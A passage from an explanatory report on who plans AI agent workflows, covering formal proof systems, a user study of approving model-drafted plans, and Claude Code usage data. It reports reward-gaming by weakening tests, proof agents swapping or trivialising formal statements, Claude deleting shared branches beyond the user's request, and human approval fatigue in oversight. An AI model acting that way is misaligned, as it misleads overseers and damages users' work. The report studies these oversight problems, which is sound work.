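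Searching for a workflow also costs money. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) describes such searches as a loop of sampling, evaluating and iterating, and separately examines whether they are economically viable. For the firm, $44 would come to about nine cents per report in the first year, assuming the script worked as well on bugs as it did on its test questions.

Her inspection goes out of date when the firm changes the model that carries out the steps. AFlow used DeepSeek-V2.5 to find a workflow that scored 94.7% on HumanEval with that model but 90.8% with GPT-4o-mini, slightly below the best hand-designed method.

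Hu and colleagues argue that explicit workflows make AI systems easier to control and audit. They inspected the generated code by hand and ran it in isolated environments, in case it did something destructive by mistake. This kind of inspection supports the claim that explicit workflows are easier to check. In both Agentless and a searched workflow, a person can read the whole program in advance and the final patch afterwards, though no one will read the 40 patches and 40 tests in between. An agent's final patch is just as easy to read, but a person who wants to know how the agent produced it may have to read through a hundred turns, the limit that Yang and colleagues set.

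Engineers wrote the plan for Agentless only at the level of stages. They decided that the model would find the fault and then write a patch, but left the patch itself to the model. Engineers do not write the plan when automated search produces the workflow, even if an engineer later approves every line, or when an agent fixes the bug, even if its instructions suggest some stages.

The claim about stopping holds better for fixed workflows than for agents, whoever wrote the workflow. In a fixed workflow, a program starts each call, as in MAKER, but the firm can add a pause after any stage and know exactly what the system will have done by then. The firm can also interrupt an agent, but it won't know in advance what the agent will be doing at that point.

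Kimi-Dev's training on test results weakens the training claim, even though engineers chose its stages. AFlow selects the plan itself in a similar way. Its search changes no model's weights, but it keeps whichever workflow scores best, much as training keeps whatever earns a reward. If the firm scored workflows by how many tests passed at the end, and let the model edit those tests, a step that weakened the failing ones would raise the score, and the search would keep it. An engineer would probably notice an instruction to delete failing tests, but might well accept one to bring the tests into line with the current code.

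## Formal proofs: outlines written by mathematicians and by models

Formal mathematics has a much stricter check than software tests, which show little more than that a patch works in the cases someone thought to test. A program can verify every step of a proof and how the steps combine, so this field shows how much a plan's author still matters when the checking is this thorough.

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The user enters definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. These proofs take a long time to write because they have to spell out details that a textbook leaves to the reader.

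A proof outline is a list of intermediate claims that lead to the theorem, with their proofs left blank. It is a plan in this report's sense: each claim is a step, and the executor is whatever program or model fills in the blanks. For a theorem *T* and claims *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, the proof assistant has to confirm that

$$\vdash C_i\ \text{ for every } i\qquad\text{and}\qquad C_1,\dots,C_n\vdash T$$

where ⊢ means that whatever is on its right has a proof from whatever is on its left. (In practice, the proof of a claim may also use the claims before it.) The left-hand condition covers the steps and the right-hand one covers their combination. In Ought's film-review experiment, people had to judge by eye whether the subclaims supported the claim, and they sometimes got it wrong.

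### Human and model drafts for the same prover

In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022) gave the same prover outlines based on proofs written by people and by models. They used miniF2F, a set of 488 problems at high-school competition level, split equally between validation and test sets. Their method has three stages.

1. A person or a language model drafts a proof in ordinary mathematical language.
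2. Codex, an OpenAI model, turns the draft into an outline in Isabelle, following a few examples.
3. An automated prover that uses no language model tries to fill each blank with 11 standard tactics, then with a search tool called Sledgehammer.

One problem, from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for a proof that the fraction (21*n* + 4)/(14*n* + 3) is in lowest terms for every natural number *n*. Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical text, wrote a draft that led to this outline:

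1. 21*n* + 4 = (14*n* + 3) + (7*n* + 1).
2. 14*n* + 3 = 2(7*n* + 1) + 1.
3. The greatest common divisor of 7*n* + 1 and 1 is 1.
4. Therefore the greatest common divisor of 21*n* + 4 and 14*n* + 3 is 1.

Any number that divides both the top and the bottom of the fraction also divides their difference, 7*n* + 1, so by the second claim it divides 1. The prover filled in all the blanks. If the outline had ended its second claim with "+ 2", the claim would have been false and the prover could not have proved it, so the attempt would have failed. A bad outline can waste computing time, but Isabelle will still not accept a false theorem.

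The table shows the share of problems proved, with up to 100 outlines per problem.

| Source of the draft | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| No draft or outline (prover alone) | 18.0% | 20.9% |
| No draft (Codex writes the outline directly) | 38.9% | 34.0% |
| Codex | 40.6% | 35.3% |
| Minerva, 62 billion parameters | 43.9% | 37.7% |
| Minerva, 540 billion parameters | 42.6% | 38.9% |
| People | 42.6% | 39.3% |

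On the test set, human drafts led to one more proof than those of the largest Minerva model. When the researchers allowed 200 outlines per problem, the model's drafts led to 209 proofs over both sets and the human drafts to 203. The model had the advantage of variety, since it supplied 100 different drafts per problem and people supplied one. The human draft for the Olympiad problem above never led to a proof, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that human proofs sometimes leave gaps too large for the prover to fill.

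This comparison is the closest in the literature to a fair test of human against model planners, but Codex wrote every formal outline. People supplied the ideas for some of the plans but wrote none in full. The drafts also mattered less than the headline figures suggest. Human drafts added 18 points to the prover's score on the test set, but Codex gained 13 of those points with no draft.

Jiang and colleagues also read 50 of Minerva's drafts that had led to valid proofs. Only 29 were correct, while 16 contained a clear mistake and five were nonsense that restated the conclusion. In 13 of the 21 bad cases, the prover found the proof mostly without the draft's help, and in the other eight, Codex skipped or corrected the error. An approver would have been right to reject these 21 drafts, but accepting them did no harm.

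### Provers that write their own claims

By 2025, general-purpose models could write outlines directly in Lean. In *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025), the planner is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the main executor is a smaller model specialised in formal proofs. Lean checks each outline while the proofs of its claims are still blank. The smaller model then gets four attempts at each claim. If they all fail, Gemini judges whether the claim is true. If it judges the claim false, the system returns to the outline. Otherwise, Gemini tries to write a short proof itself, and if that fails, it splits the claim into smaller ones, up to five levels deep.

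Hilbert proved all but two of the 244 miniF2F test problems, while the small model alone proved about three-quarters of them in four attempts. On PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems, Hilbert proved 70.0%, but only 13.3% when the researchers replaced Gemini with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. A better planner therefore seems to matter a great deal here, unlike on the web tasks. However, Gemini also wrote some of the proofs, so planning does not explain the whole difference.

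In Hilbert, a model writes the plans, but researchers fixed the order of the calls, so the design is still bounded. Mistakes increase the amount of computation, which can reach 11,300 calls for a single problem, but they do not make a finished proof less reliable.

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, went further and trained the planner on outcomes. They had a large general model write outlines and a small one fill them in. They used the completed proofs to start training a new model, then continued with reinforcement learning, mainly with a reward of 1 if Lean accepted the whole proof and 0 if it didn't. The largest version proved 88.9% of the miniF2F test problems, given 8,192 attempts at each.

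During training, the model's proofs often departed from the outlines it had just written. Early in training, Ren and colleagues penalized proofs that left out planned claims, and they found that this improved accuracy, especially on hard theorems. These departures are harmless to someone who relies only on the theorem.

This model is a planner trained on outcomes, and the training claim fails for it. But it is rewarded for what the user wants, a valid proof of a fixed statement. It can earn that reward without a valid proof only if it can change the statement or exploit a fault in the checker, whereas a planner rewarded for reports that lead to investment can earn its reward with a misleading report.

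Both sets of results are now out of date. Asher, Cao and colleagues noted in *Numina Fuse* (October 2026) that several systems report proofs of all 672 problems in the current PutnamBench.

### Blueprints for long proofs

A research-level proof can need thousands of intermediate claims. Mathematicians who formalise one in Lean usually begin with a blueprint, which *LeanArchitect* (2026) defines as a dependency graph that links the informal mathematics to the formal statements. Each entry shows which earlier results it uses and whether Lean has checked it.

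Blueprints achieved something close to what Ought wanted from factored cognition. In Terence Tao's project on the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, non-experts could take on single lemmas without keeping the whole proof in mind, according to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026). In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Alex Kontorovich describes a similar arrangement for the prime number theorem, in which software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend would each volunteer to prove one goal.

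AI systems have since taken over much of this work, starting with the proofs. In 2024, Sidharth Hariharan and Maryna Viazovska launched a project to formalise Viazovska's proof of the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. Their team wrote a detailed blueprint and much of the code. According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), its system Gauss then took five days to prove everything that remained, work the team had expected to take six more months. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* credits Gauss only with helping to complete certain intermediate steps. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) credits it with the final stages of the verification.

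Gauss then formalised the 24-dimensional case in two weeks, using the published paper and its own literature searches. According to Math, Inc., no one wrote a blueprint for it. But the two proofs use similar techniques, so Gauss could presumably reuse much of what the team had planned for eight dimensions.

| Project | Who planned the formal proof | Who wrote the formal proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing, dimension 8 | Mathematicians | Mathematicians, then Gauss |
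| Sphere packing, dimension 24 | Gauss, from the paper | Gauss |
| Strong prime number theorem | Gauss, with human guidance | Mostly Gauss |
| Bounded gaps between primes | The project team | AxiomProver, an AI system |
| Kakeya conjecture, dimension 3 | People and AI agents | AI agents |

Math, Inc. reports that people guided the work on the strong prime number theorem and reviewed key lemmas. For *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*, Aanegola, Alfarano and colleagues wrote the blueprint before AxiomProver started, and reviewed and reorganised its code afterwards.

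Who did the planning changed during the Kakeya project. The Kakeya conjecture concerns sets that contain a line segment of length one in every direction, and its proof for three-dimensional space is recent. Starting in May 2026, a team worked in Numina Fuse, where agents can draft a blueprint and people review it. Fuse first ran its agents in a fixed order and later let one agent decide what to delegate. In the last two weeks, a single researcher directed Anthropic's Claude models outside Fuse and added about 592,000 lines, some of them copied from earlier work.

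Asher and colleagues conclude that blueprints have become a bottleneck because they fall out of date and constrain how agents split the problem. They estimate that this last phase produced code two to five times as fast as Fuse, though lines of code are a poor measure of mathematics. The phase also used newer models, so the comparison does not show that giving up the blueprint caused the gain.

### What people still have to read

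A proof assistant can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. One Kakeya agent, unable to prove a lemma, replaced it with a stronger statement that was not provable, and a mathematician caught the change. Another agent proved a proposition whose formal version assumed that a shape built from tubes was exactly a plank. This is impossible, so the proposition was true only because it never applied to anything. A newer model found this error after earlier reviewers had missed it.

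Such errors are common. Asher and colleagues cite a later revision of miniF2F that found mismatches between the formal and informal versions of more than half its problems. They also describe Atlas, a library that AI agents built from textbooks. Within hours of its release, experts found theorems in it that assumed their own conclusions, and an AI judge had given full marks to a tautology.

Asher and colleagues recommend that people stop reviewing routine lemmas and concentrate on the definitions, the main statements and the decision to accept a release. An engineer reading 10,000 lines a day would need two months to read the whole Kakeya proof. Someone who trusts the definitions and the main statement can let Lean check the rest instead of approving each step, and doesn't need to know who wrote the outline to judge whether the proof is correct.

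The author still affects whether others can use the proof. Gauss's code for the sphere-packing project reached 500,000 lines before Math, Inc. had Gauss reduce it to about 200,000. Asher and colleagues expect the hard questions to be which definitions to build on and whether later projects can reuse the results.

### Checked plans for action

Formal checking also works for some plans of action. *TwoStep* (Singh, Traum and Thomason, 2024) divides tasks between two simulated robots using PDDL, the planning language from the web experiments. GPT-4 proposes a subgoal for a helper, such as inflating the spare tyre while the main robot removes the flat one. A conventional planning program works out the helper's steps, then plans the rest of the task from the state the helper will leave. If the subgoal is faulty, one robot does the whole task. GPT-4 therefore affects how long the task takes, but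 not whether the plan reaches the goal.

Singh and colleagues also had a graduate student who knew PDDL write subgoals for 16 of the tasks, which took 70 minutes. Plans based on the student's subgoals averaged 57.1 steps, against 58.9 with GPT-4's. The student did slightly better in three of the four kinds of task. *TwoStep*, by Bai, Singh and colleagues, later extended the method to four robots and describes the model's subgoals as matching the expert's. Because the comparison used only one expert and 16 tasks, "close to" would be safer than "matching".

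The guarantee applies only within the formal description of the world. When Singh and colleagues ran the method in a simulated kitchen, the robots sometimes blocked each other, which the plans had not allowed for. The software freed them by sending one to a random place. Over four kitchen tasks, two robots took as many steps on average as a single robot would have.

A formal description of a real firm can miss many more facts. If the espresso firm writes its plan for changing suppliers in PDDL, a planner can guarantee that the new supplier confirms its delivery dates before anyone cancels the old contract. But in PDDL, an action changes only the facts listed as its effects. If the old supplier also provides the parts for repairs, and the description omits this, the planner will certify a plan that leaves the workshops without parts.

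Checking a proof before anyone relies on it also limits the harm from failed attempts. Hilbert can discard a hundred bad outlines with no lasting effect, unlike the firm, which cannot undo a cancelled contract. The search for a proof can still have side effects, because the agents run programs. Building a Lean file written by an agent can execute arbitrary code, whatever theorem the file proves, so Fuse confines each agent.

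The intermediate claims in a proof also affect nobody, so an odd route to a theorem is as good as an elegant one. The steps in a restructuring plan include dismissals, and a program that checked the plan only against five-year profit would ignore the harm those dismissals do.

Many goals cannot be stated formally. A program could confirm that every price in the manager's report on Poland matches its source, but not that the nine steps gave a fair picture of the market, because nobody knows how to define a fair picture in a formal language. A person has to judge that by reading the plan or the report.

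## A user study of people approving and editing model-drafted plans

No proof assistant can check a plan for booking a repair or moving money between accounts, so a person has to read it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured how well people do this. The study showed 248 people a model's plans for six everyday tasks, three of them flawed, and recorded whether people trusted the plans, what they changed, and whether the tasks got done.

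### The set-up

He and colleagues recruited the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model. The tasks were simulated, so no real money or flights were involved.

The assistant drafts a plan with numbered main steps, each divided into substeps. It then turns each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer, and fills in details such as the amount.

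Participants worked in four groups of about 60. Two groups could edit the plan before it ran, by rewording, adding, deleting or splitting steps, while the other two had to use it as drafted. In each pair, one group supervised the run and could accept each action, give feedback on it or replace it with their own. For the other group, the run was automatic.

Participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, but they could not reject a plan outright. A "yes" is the closest thing to approval in this study.

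The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5. A 5 covers the whole request in enough detail. A 3 or 4 covers it, but has a step that doesn't match the right action or lacks a detail the action needs. A 2 covers the request but breaks the format, and a 1 leaves part of it out. Trust is "calibrated" when it agrees with the rating:

$$\text{calibrated trust}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if a person trusts a plan rated 5 or distrusts one rated below 5}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

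A group's score is the average of these ones and zeros. A similar score for the run compares people's trust with whether the outcome was correct.

### Two currency trades and one action

In the first task, a customer wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. Shortened, the model's plan was:

1. Log in to the account.
2. Conduct the foreign exchange transactions.
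   - Buy 10,000 euros.
   - Check the dollar holdings and sell 5,000 dollars.

This is fine as ordinary English, but the assistant turns each main step into only one action, so it logs in, buys the euros and never sells the dollars. To get both trades, someone has to split the second step in two. A tutorial had explained the rule, and the editing screen had a button for splitting steps.

Of the participants who could not edit the plan, 80–89% trusted it, and none of them got both trades. In the groups that could edit it, only 10–13% got both. Supervising the run did not help people who had the original plan. They could see that a trade was missing, but the software did not let them add a step once the run had started.

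People were more likely to notice the problem after the assistant had acted. Only 11–20% of those with the original plan distrusted the plan, but 44–48% distrusted the outcome. By then the assistant had already bought the euros, and more than half of these participants still trusted a result that was missing one of the two trades.

### Trusting good and bad plans alike

The table gives the results for all six tasks. A range covers the two groups in question.

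| Task | Model's plan | People who trusted it (no editing) | Rating before and after editing | Correct outcome, no involvement | Correct outcome, editing and supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades | Flawed | 80–89% | 2.0 → 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 13% |
| Credit-card payment | Flawed | 79–89% | 3.0 → 2.9 | 78% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 90–97% | 3.0 → 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 52% |
| Alarms | Correct | 94–97% | 5.0 → 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 82% |
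| Return flight | Correct | 84–87% | 5.0 → 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 5.0 → 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 22% |

Participants who could not edit had calibrated trust of 0.03 to 0.21 on the flawed plans, so 79–97% of them trusted a flawed plan. On average, they trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones. All four groups averaged about 0.50 for calibrated trust over the six tasks, the score someone would get by trusting every plan.

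In the earlier example of the espresso firm's board, approval removed most of the unsound plans. But if people approve sound and unsound plans equally often, the accepted plans contain the same share of unsound ones as the plans the model proposed.

The measure exaggerates the problem, because a plan's rating could differ greatly from how often the task succeeded. The credit-card plan lost marks because the customer had given only the last five digits of the card number and no step looked up the rest. He and colleagues therefore counted trust in this plan as a mistake, yet the assistant completed the task 78% of the time without help. They counted trust in the Japan plan as correct, although the assistant usually chose an itinerary that did not fit the request and succeeded only 6% of the time. The currency plan is the clearest evidence of misplaced trust, because at least 80% of people trusted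 it and it failed every time nobody edited it.

The flawed plans were all for tasks that people in a small pilot study had rated as riskier, and the correct plans were all for tasks rated as safer. People might be expected to read a plan for moving money more carefully than one for setting an alarm, so it is more worrying that they trusted the flawed and correct plans equally.

### Editing often made plans worse

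Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. After these edits, the average rating fell from 3.8 to 3.6–3.7. Every correct plan got worse on average, and only the currency plan improved.

The alarm task was to set an alarm for 7:30 every weekday morning, then move Thursday's to eight in the evening. The model's plan was correct, and the assistant succeeded 95% of the time when it ran that plan unedited and unsupervised. When people edited the plan but didn't supervise the run, the success rate fell to 75%.

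| Average over the six tasks | Automatic run | Supervised run |
|---|---|---|
| Plan as drafted | 54% | 53% |
| Plan open to editing | 47% | 56% |

These differences are too small to be statistically significant. People who could edit also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plans. One participant found the planning difficult and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

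Plans rated 1 or 2 led to a correct outcome 1.8% of the time, compared with 59% for plans rated 3 or 4 and 66.7% for those rated 5. The 1.8% figure comes largely from the currency task, the only one whose original plan was rated below 3. Good plans sometimes failed too, as they did in the web experiments. When a plan rated 5 failed, the assistant had usually filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a valid action.

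### How far these results apply

The manager of the espresso firm has more reason to read carefully than these participants had. They earned about £8 an hour, plus five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result, and were not trading their own money, so overlooking the missing currency trade cost them very little.

Some of the "flaws" were also mainly breaches of the assistant's format. In the television task, the plan's last step was to send the customer the reservation number. This was sensible, but the assistant had no action for it, and in the example run it requested the repair a second time. The right edit was to delete the step. Participants had to learn to think this way from a short tutorial, whereas a manager who used the same assistant every week would probably learn how it behaves.

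This makes the study weaker evidence about people's general ability to judge plans, but the flaws still matter because a plan only works if the executor interprets it as the reader does. A newer model would probably handle both trades correctly, and its remaining mistakes might be less obvious than a missing trade. The study also covered only accidental flaws. A planner that had learned from its rewards to favour cheerful market reports could write a plan with no format errors.

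### The group that wrote its own plans

No group wrote plans from scratch, so the experiment cannot show whether people did badly because planning in this format was hard or because they began with the model's draft. Someone who had to write out the currency trades might have made them two separate steps, but might also have written a worse plan for Japan than the model did.

A draft could do harm through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point supplied by someone else. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports substantial anchoring on AI drafts in a writing experiment. Most participants used the AI for a first draft or a structure, then edited the text to sound more like themselves. Those with an incentive to be original tended to report relying on the AI less, and a few participants rejected its draft altogether. This suggests that incentives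 can weaken anchoring, but the experiment concerned prose rather than plans, so it may not show whether an editor who gives the market report a personal voice would also consider whether it needs a section on repair costs.

In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) recorded how much people changed a model's plans for their own work. Cocoa is a document editor for researchers. A user highlights a question, chooses one of several plans that a model proposes, edits it, and assigns each step to herself or to the model. Sixteen researchers tried it on open questions from their own projects. They edited 28 of the 86 completed steps in their plans, or about a third. They also added 12 steps and deleted four.

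These researchers accepted most steps as drafted, even though they knew the subject well. The drafts could have anchored them, or the drafts could have been good. We can't tell without knowing what they would have written alone. In either case, the authorship claim is weak for their plans because the model chose most of the steps.

An experiment with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system, comes closer to the missing comparison, though another model simulated the user. In Magentic-UI, a model drafts a plan in plain sentences, and the user can edit it or ask for changes before pressing a button to accept it. Other model calls then carry out the plan by browsing the web, writing code and handling files. If the plan has to change during the run, the system asks the user to approve the new version.

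Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, tested this with two kinds of simulated user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require web searches, calculations and reading files. The system ran on GPT-4o. One simulated user was also GPT-4o, with access to a human-written plan for each question, which it used to give feedback and help. The other was o4-mini, a stronger model, without these plans.

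| Who helped Magentic-UI | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.3% |
| A stronger model | 42.6% |
| The same model with a human-written plan | 51.9% |

Human planning may explain only part of this gain, because the human plans often contained the answer to the question. Mozannar and colleagues instructed the simulated user not to reveal the answer, and found that it did so in only 6% of tasks where Magentic-UI gave the final answer. In another 18% of tasks, Magentic-UI gave no final answer and the simulated user supplied one. If all of those answers were right, they could account for 18 of the 21.6 points gained. The stronger model also achieved more than half of the gain without a human-written plan.

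The result shows that an agent benefits from a well-informed helper. Magentic-UI asked for help during the run in only 10% of tasks when the human plans were available. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of a human choosing the steps, and the simulated user does not get bored or press "accept" to save time, as a real person might.

A proper test would randomly assign people to write a plan, edit a model's draft or approve a draft unchanged, and then give all the plans to the same executor. It would have to record how long each group took as well as the outcomes, because a manager who could write a slightly better plan than the model might still reasonably prefer the draft if it saved her an hour.

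### What might help an approver

Researchers have mostly tested whether experience with AI tools helps people, rather than knowledge of the subject. In He and colleagues' study, people's self-rated experience with language models had almost no correlation with calibrated trust in the plans or with success. Those with more experience of automatic assistants tended to have slightly worse calibrated trust in the outcomes. Subject knowledge might have helped a currency trader spot the missing trade. Cocoa's participants had such knowledge and used it, for example by adding papers that the model had missed, but the study didn't independently measure whether this improved their plans.

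Seeing alternative plans could also help, and Cocoa offers a choice of them. Study participants found Cocoa easier to steer than a chat window with the same model (a median score of 4 out of 5, compared with 3), but rated the two about equally useful. The chat window lacked all of Cocoa's planning features, so the study doesn't show whether the choice of plans helped make Cocoa easier to steer.

None of these studies varied how long people had to read a plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a related test, in which people doing writing tasks rated whether an AI's plan and draft were ready to use. Some then saw a prompt meant to make them reconsider. People shown the plan's assumptions changed their ratings more often than people shown no prompt, though the effect was small. "What if" questions made no clear difference. The researchers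 counted changes in either direction, so more changes need not mean better judgement.

Checks during the run have the best evidence so far, though it is mixed. In the Japan task, supervision raised the share of correct outcomes from 6% to 23% when people had the original plan. That plan left the choice of itinerary to the user, but in automatic runs the assistant chose one itself. People who supervised could correct its choice. He and colleagues conclude that supervising execution helps more consistently than editing plans. Supervision does not help with an omission like the missing currency trade unless people can also change the plan.

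Cocoa lets users pause after a step, correct its output and rewrite the steps that follow. Several participants checked the model's list of papers before letting it continue, and some changed direction after seeing what it had found. A step that the user keeps for herself also stops the run until she has done it, so the claim about stopping has some support at the points she cares about most.

People don't always use these controls. In the laboratory, most participants gave every step to the model, partly out of curiosity and because they had little time. Seven of them then volunteered to use Cocoa on real projects for a week. They kept more steps for themselves, especially strategic decisions, close reading and developing the main research ideas. This is encouraging, but these volunteers had a direct interest in the results.

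Magentic-UI asks for permission before risky actions. Its developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system always asks before actions labeled always irreversible and never asks before those labeled never irreversible. For possibly irreversible actions, another model decides whether the user gets to approve them. In a study with 12 users, participants wanted to approve payments, but several found it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket.

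Some of these users noticed a problem and accepted the result anyway. One was comparing ticket prices for an aquarium and saw that the system was not using the official website, but decided to trust the result. Another got five recipes instead of six and considered that good enough. Accepting five recipes is reasonable, since a missing recipe hardly matters and checking takes effort. The manager may reason the same way about one of her nine steps without knowing how much that step matters.

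## Coding assistants in daily use: who makes which decisions

Many programmers now accept or reject a model's steps all day while working on their own projects. The largest published record of this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. In each turn, the user types a prompt, and Claude, the model, reads files, edits code and runs commands until it judges the request done. Claude works autonomously within a turn, but the user has more control over the session as a whole because she starts every turn. Until August 2026, the default setting for most subscribers also required her to approve commands and file changes before they happened.

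Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and Claude decides how to build it. If so, part of the authorship claim holds even when people work with an autonomous agent. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its customers stay in charge, and its own models produced these figures.

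### How the classifier divides a session

To get the two percentages, a separate model call reads a session's transcript and lists every meaningful decision in it. It labels a decision as planning if it concerns what to do, which approach to take or what counts as done. Decisions about which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use or which commands to run count as execution. The classifier then credits each decision to the user or to Claude.

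Suppose an employee of the espresso firm types "Let customers return a machine within 30 days", and Claude adds this to the web shop without asking questions. The table lists the decisions in two ways, both of which fit Anthropic's definitions.

| Decision | Who made it | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept returns in the web shop | Employee | Planning | Planning |
| Limit returns to 30 days | Employee | Planning | Planning |
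| Refund the card instead of issuing a voucher | Claude | Planning | Planning |
| Count the 30 days from dispatch, not delivery | Claude | Part of writing the code | Planning |
| Charge the customer for postage | Claude | Part of writing the code | Planning |
| Refuse machines that show signs of use | Claude | Part of writing the code | Planning |
| Choose the files to edit and the tests to run | Claude | Execution | Execution |

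The employee made two of the three planning decisions on the short list (67%) and two of the six on the long list (33%), although both lists describe the same session. The rule about dispatch is a single line of code, so a classifier could reasonably treat it as execution. It could also count as planning, because a customer whose machine spent two weeks in the post would consider it the shop's returns policy.

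Claude also had to work out the steps: find the order records, add a status for returned machines, build the page, connect it to the payment system and test the result. Those steps are a plan in the sense used here, so Claude wrote the plan, while the employee wrote a goal with one condition. The 70% figure therefore doesn't mean that people wrote 70% of the plans, because Anthropic's scheme counts many of the choices that make up a plan as execution.

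A case adapted from Anthropic's log of incidents shows that these choices can do damage. Programmers keep separate lines of work in "branches", with copies on their own computers and on a server that the team shares. A user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". Claude listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by matching a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* classes such cases as overeager behaviour, in which an agent understands the goal and tries to help but goes further than the user would have approved. The user had, in a sense, decided what to do, but Claude decided which branches counted as old and where to delete them.

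The classifier may also overstate users' role in planning when they choose between options. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which Claude paused most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of pauses). A user who picks one of three approaches written by Claude has made a planning decision, but is closer to approving a plan than to writing one.

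Anthropic checked some of the labels against automatic records, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that a classifier had labelled as writing or modifying code. That supports the labels for the type of work, but such records can't show who made a decision. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, and warns that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

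The sample also leaves out sessions in which another program calls Claude Code, which are a substantial share of its use. People presumably make fewer of the decisions in those sessions. Comparisons between groups of sessions are more reliable than the 70% figure, as long as the classifier divides decisions equally finely in each group.

### Long chains of actions

A typical session has about four turns, and Claude takes around ten actions per prompt. It took about eight actions per turn when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. A person who leaves the planning to Claude therefore has about twice as many actions to check each time it stops.

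Expert users also set off long chains of actions. Anthropic had a classifier rate each user's expertise at the task, which need not include programming skill. In its example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches the case it gets wrong. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to about 12 actions and 3,200 words.

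So a user can start a long chain of actions by specifying a great deal or very little. The accountant lets Claude choose the commands, but she has written down the rules that matter to her. Another user might get just as many actions by asking for "something to check the accounts". The number of actions measures how much work Claude did before stopping, not how much of the plan the user supplied.

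Experts also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a classifier judged that the user had got what she wanted and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, and users at intermediate level or above in 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5–7% of the others. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs had a verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

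These comparisons hold the type of work, its estimated value, the month and the subject constant, but one circularity remains. The classifier judged expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user, so a session that goes badly for other reasons could make its user look like a novice. The result is still plausible, and it bears on a question that the study of plans for everyday tasks left open. Experience with language models hardly helped people in that study, but knowledge of the subject does seem to help in coding sessions.

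### Reading a 93% approval rate

Anthropic reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the acceptance rate at 97%.

A high approval rate can mean that the proposals are good or that nobody is reading them. If 3% of commands are bad, a careful user who refuses exactly those approves 97%, but so does a user who refuses 3% at random and lets nearly all the bad ones through. To tell these users apart, we need to know how often each refuses bad commands.

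Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

This is strong evidence of inattention, because a group of careful reviewers would not have missed six out of seven clearly dangerous commands. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue alone does not explain the decline. Anthropic also published the result in a post arguing that a model should take over this kind of approval.

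People seem to treat plans differently from permission requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of permission requests. They usually see one plan per task, whereas they can see dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day. The 39% rejection rate is the most encouraging figure for designs in which a person approves a model's plan before it runs. But users who see a plan may have asked for one because they meant to read it, and a rejection may only mean that they wanted something different. The rate also doesn't show whether they rejected the right plans. In the experiment on trust in flawed plans, people accepted good and bad plans equally often.

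The approval rates also leave out actions that users have told the software not to ask about. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off. So the 93% and the 97% probably leave out the people most inclined to approve everything, and a figure for all actions would be higher.

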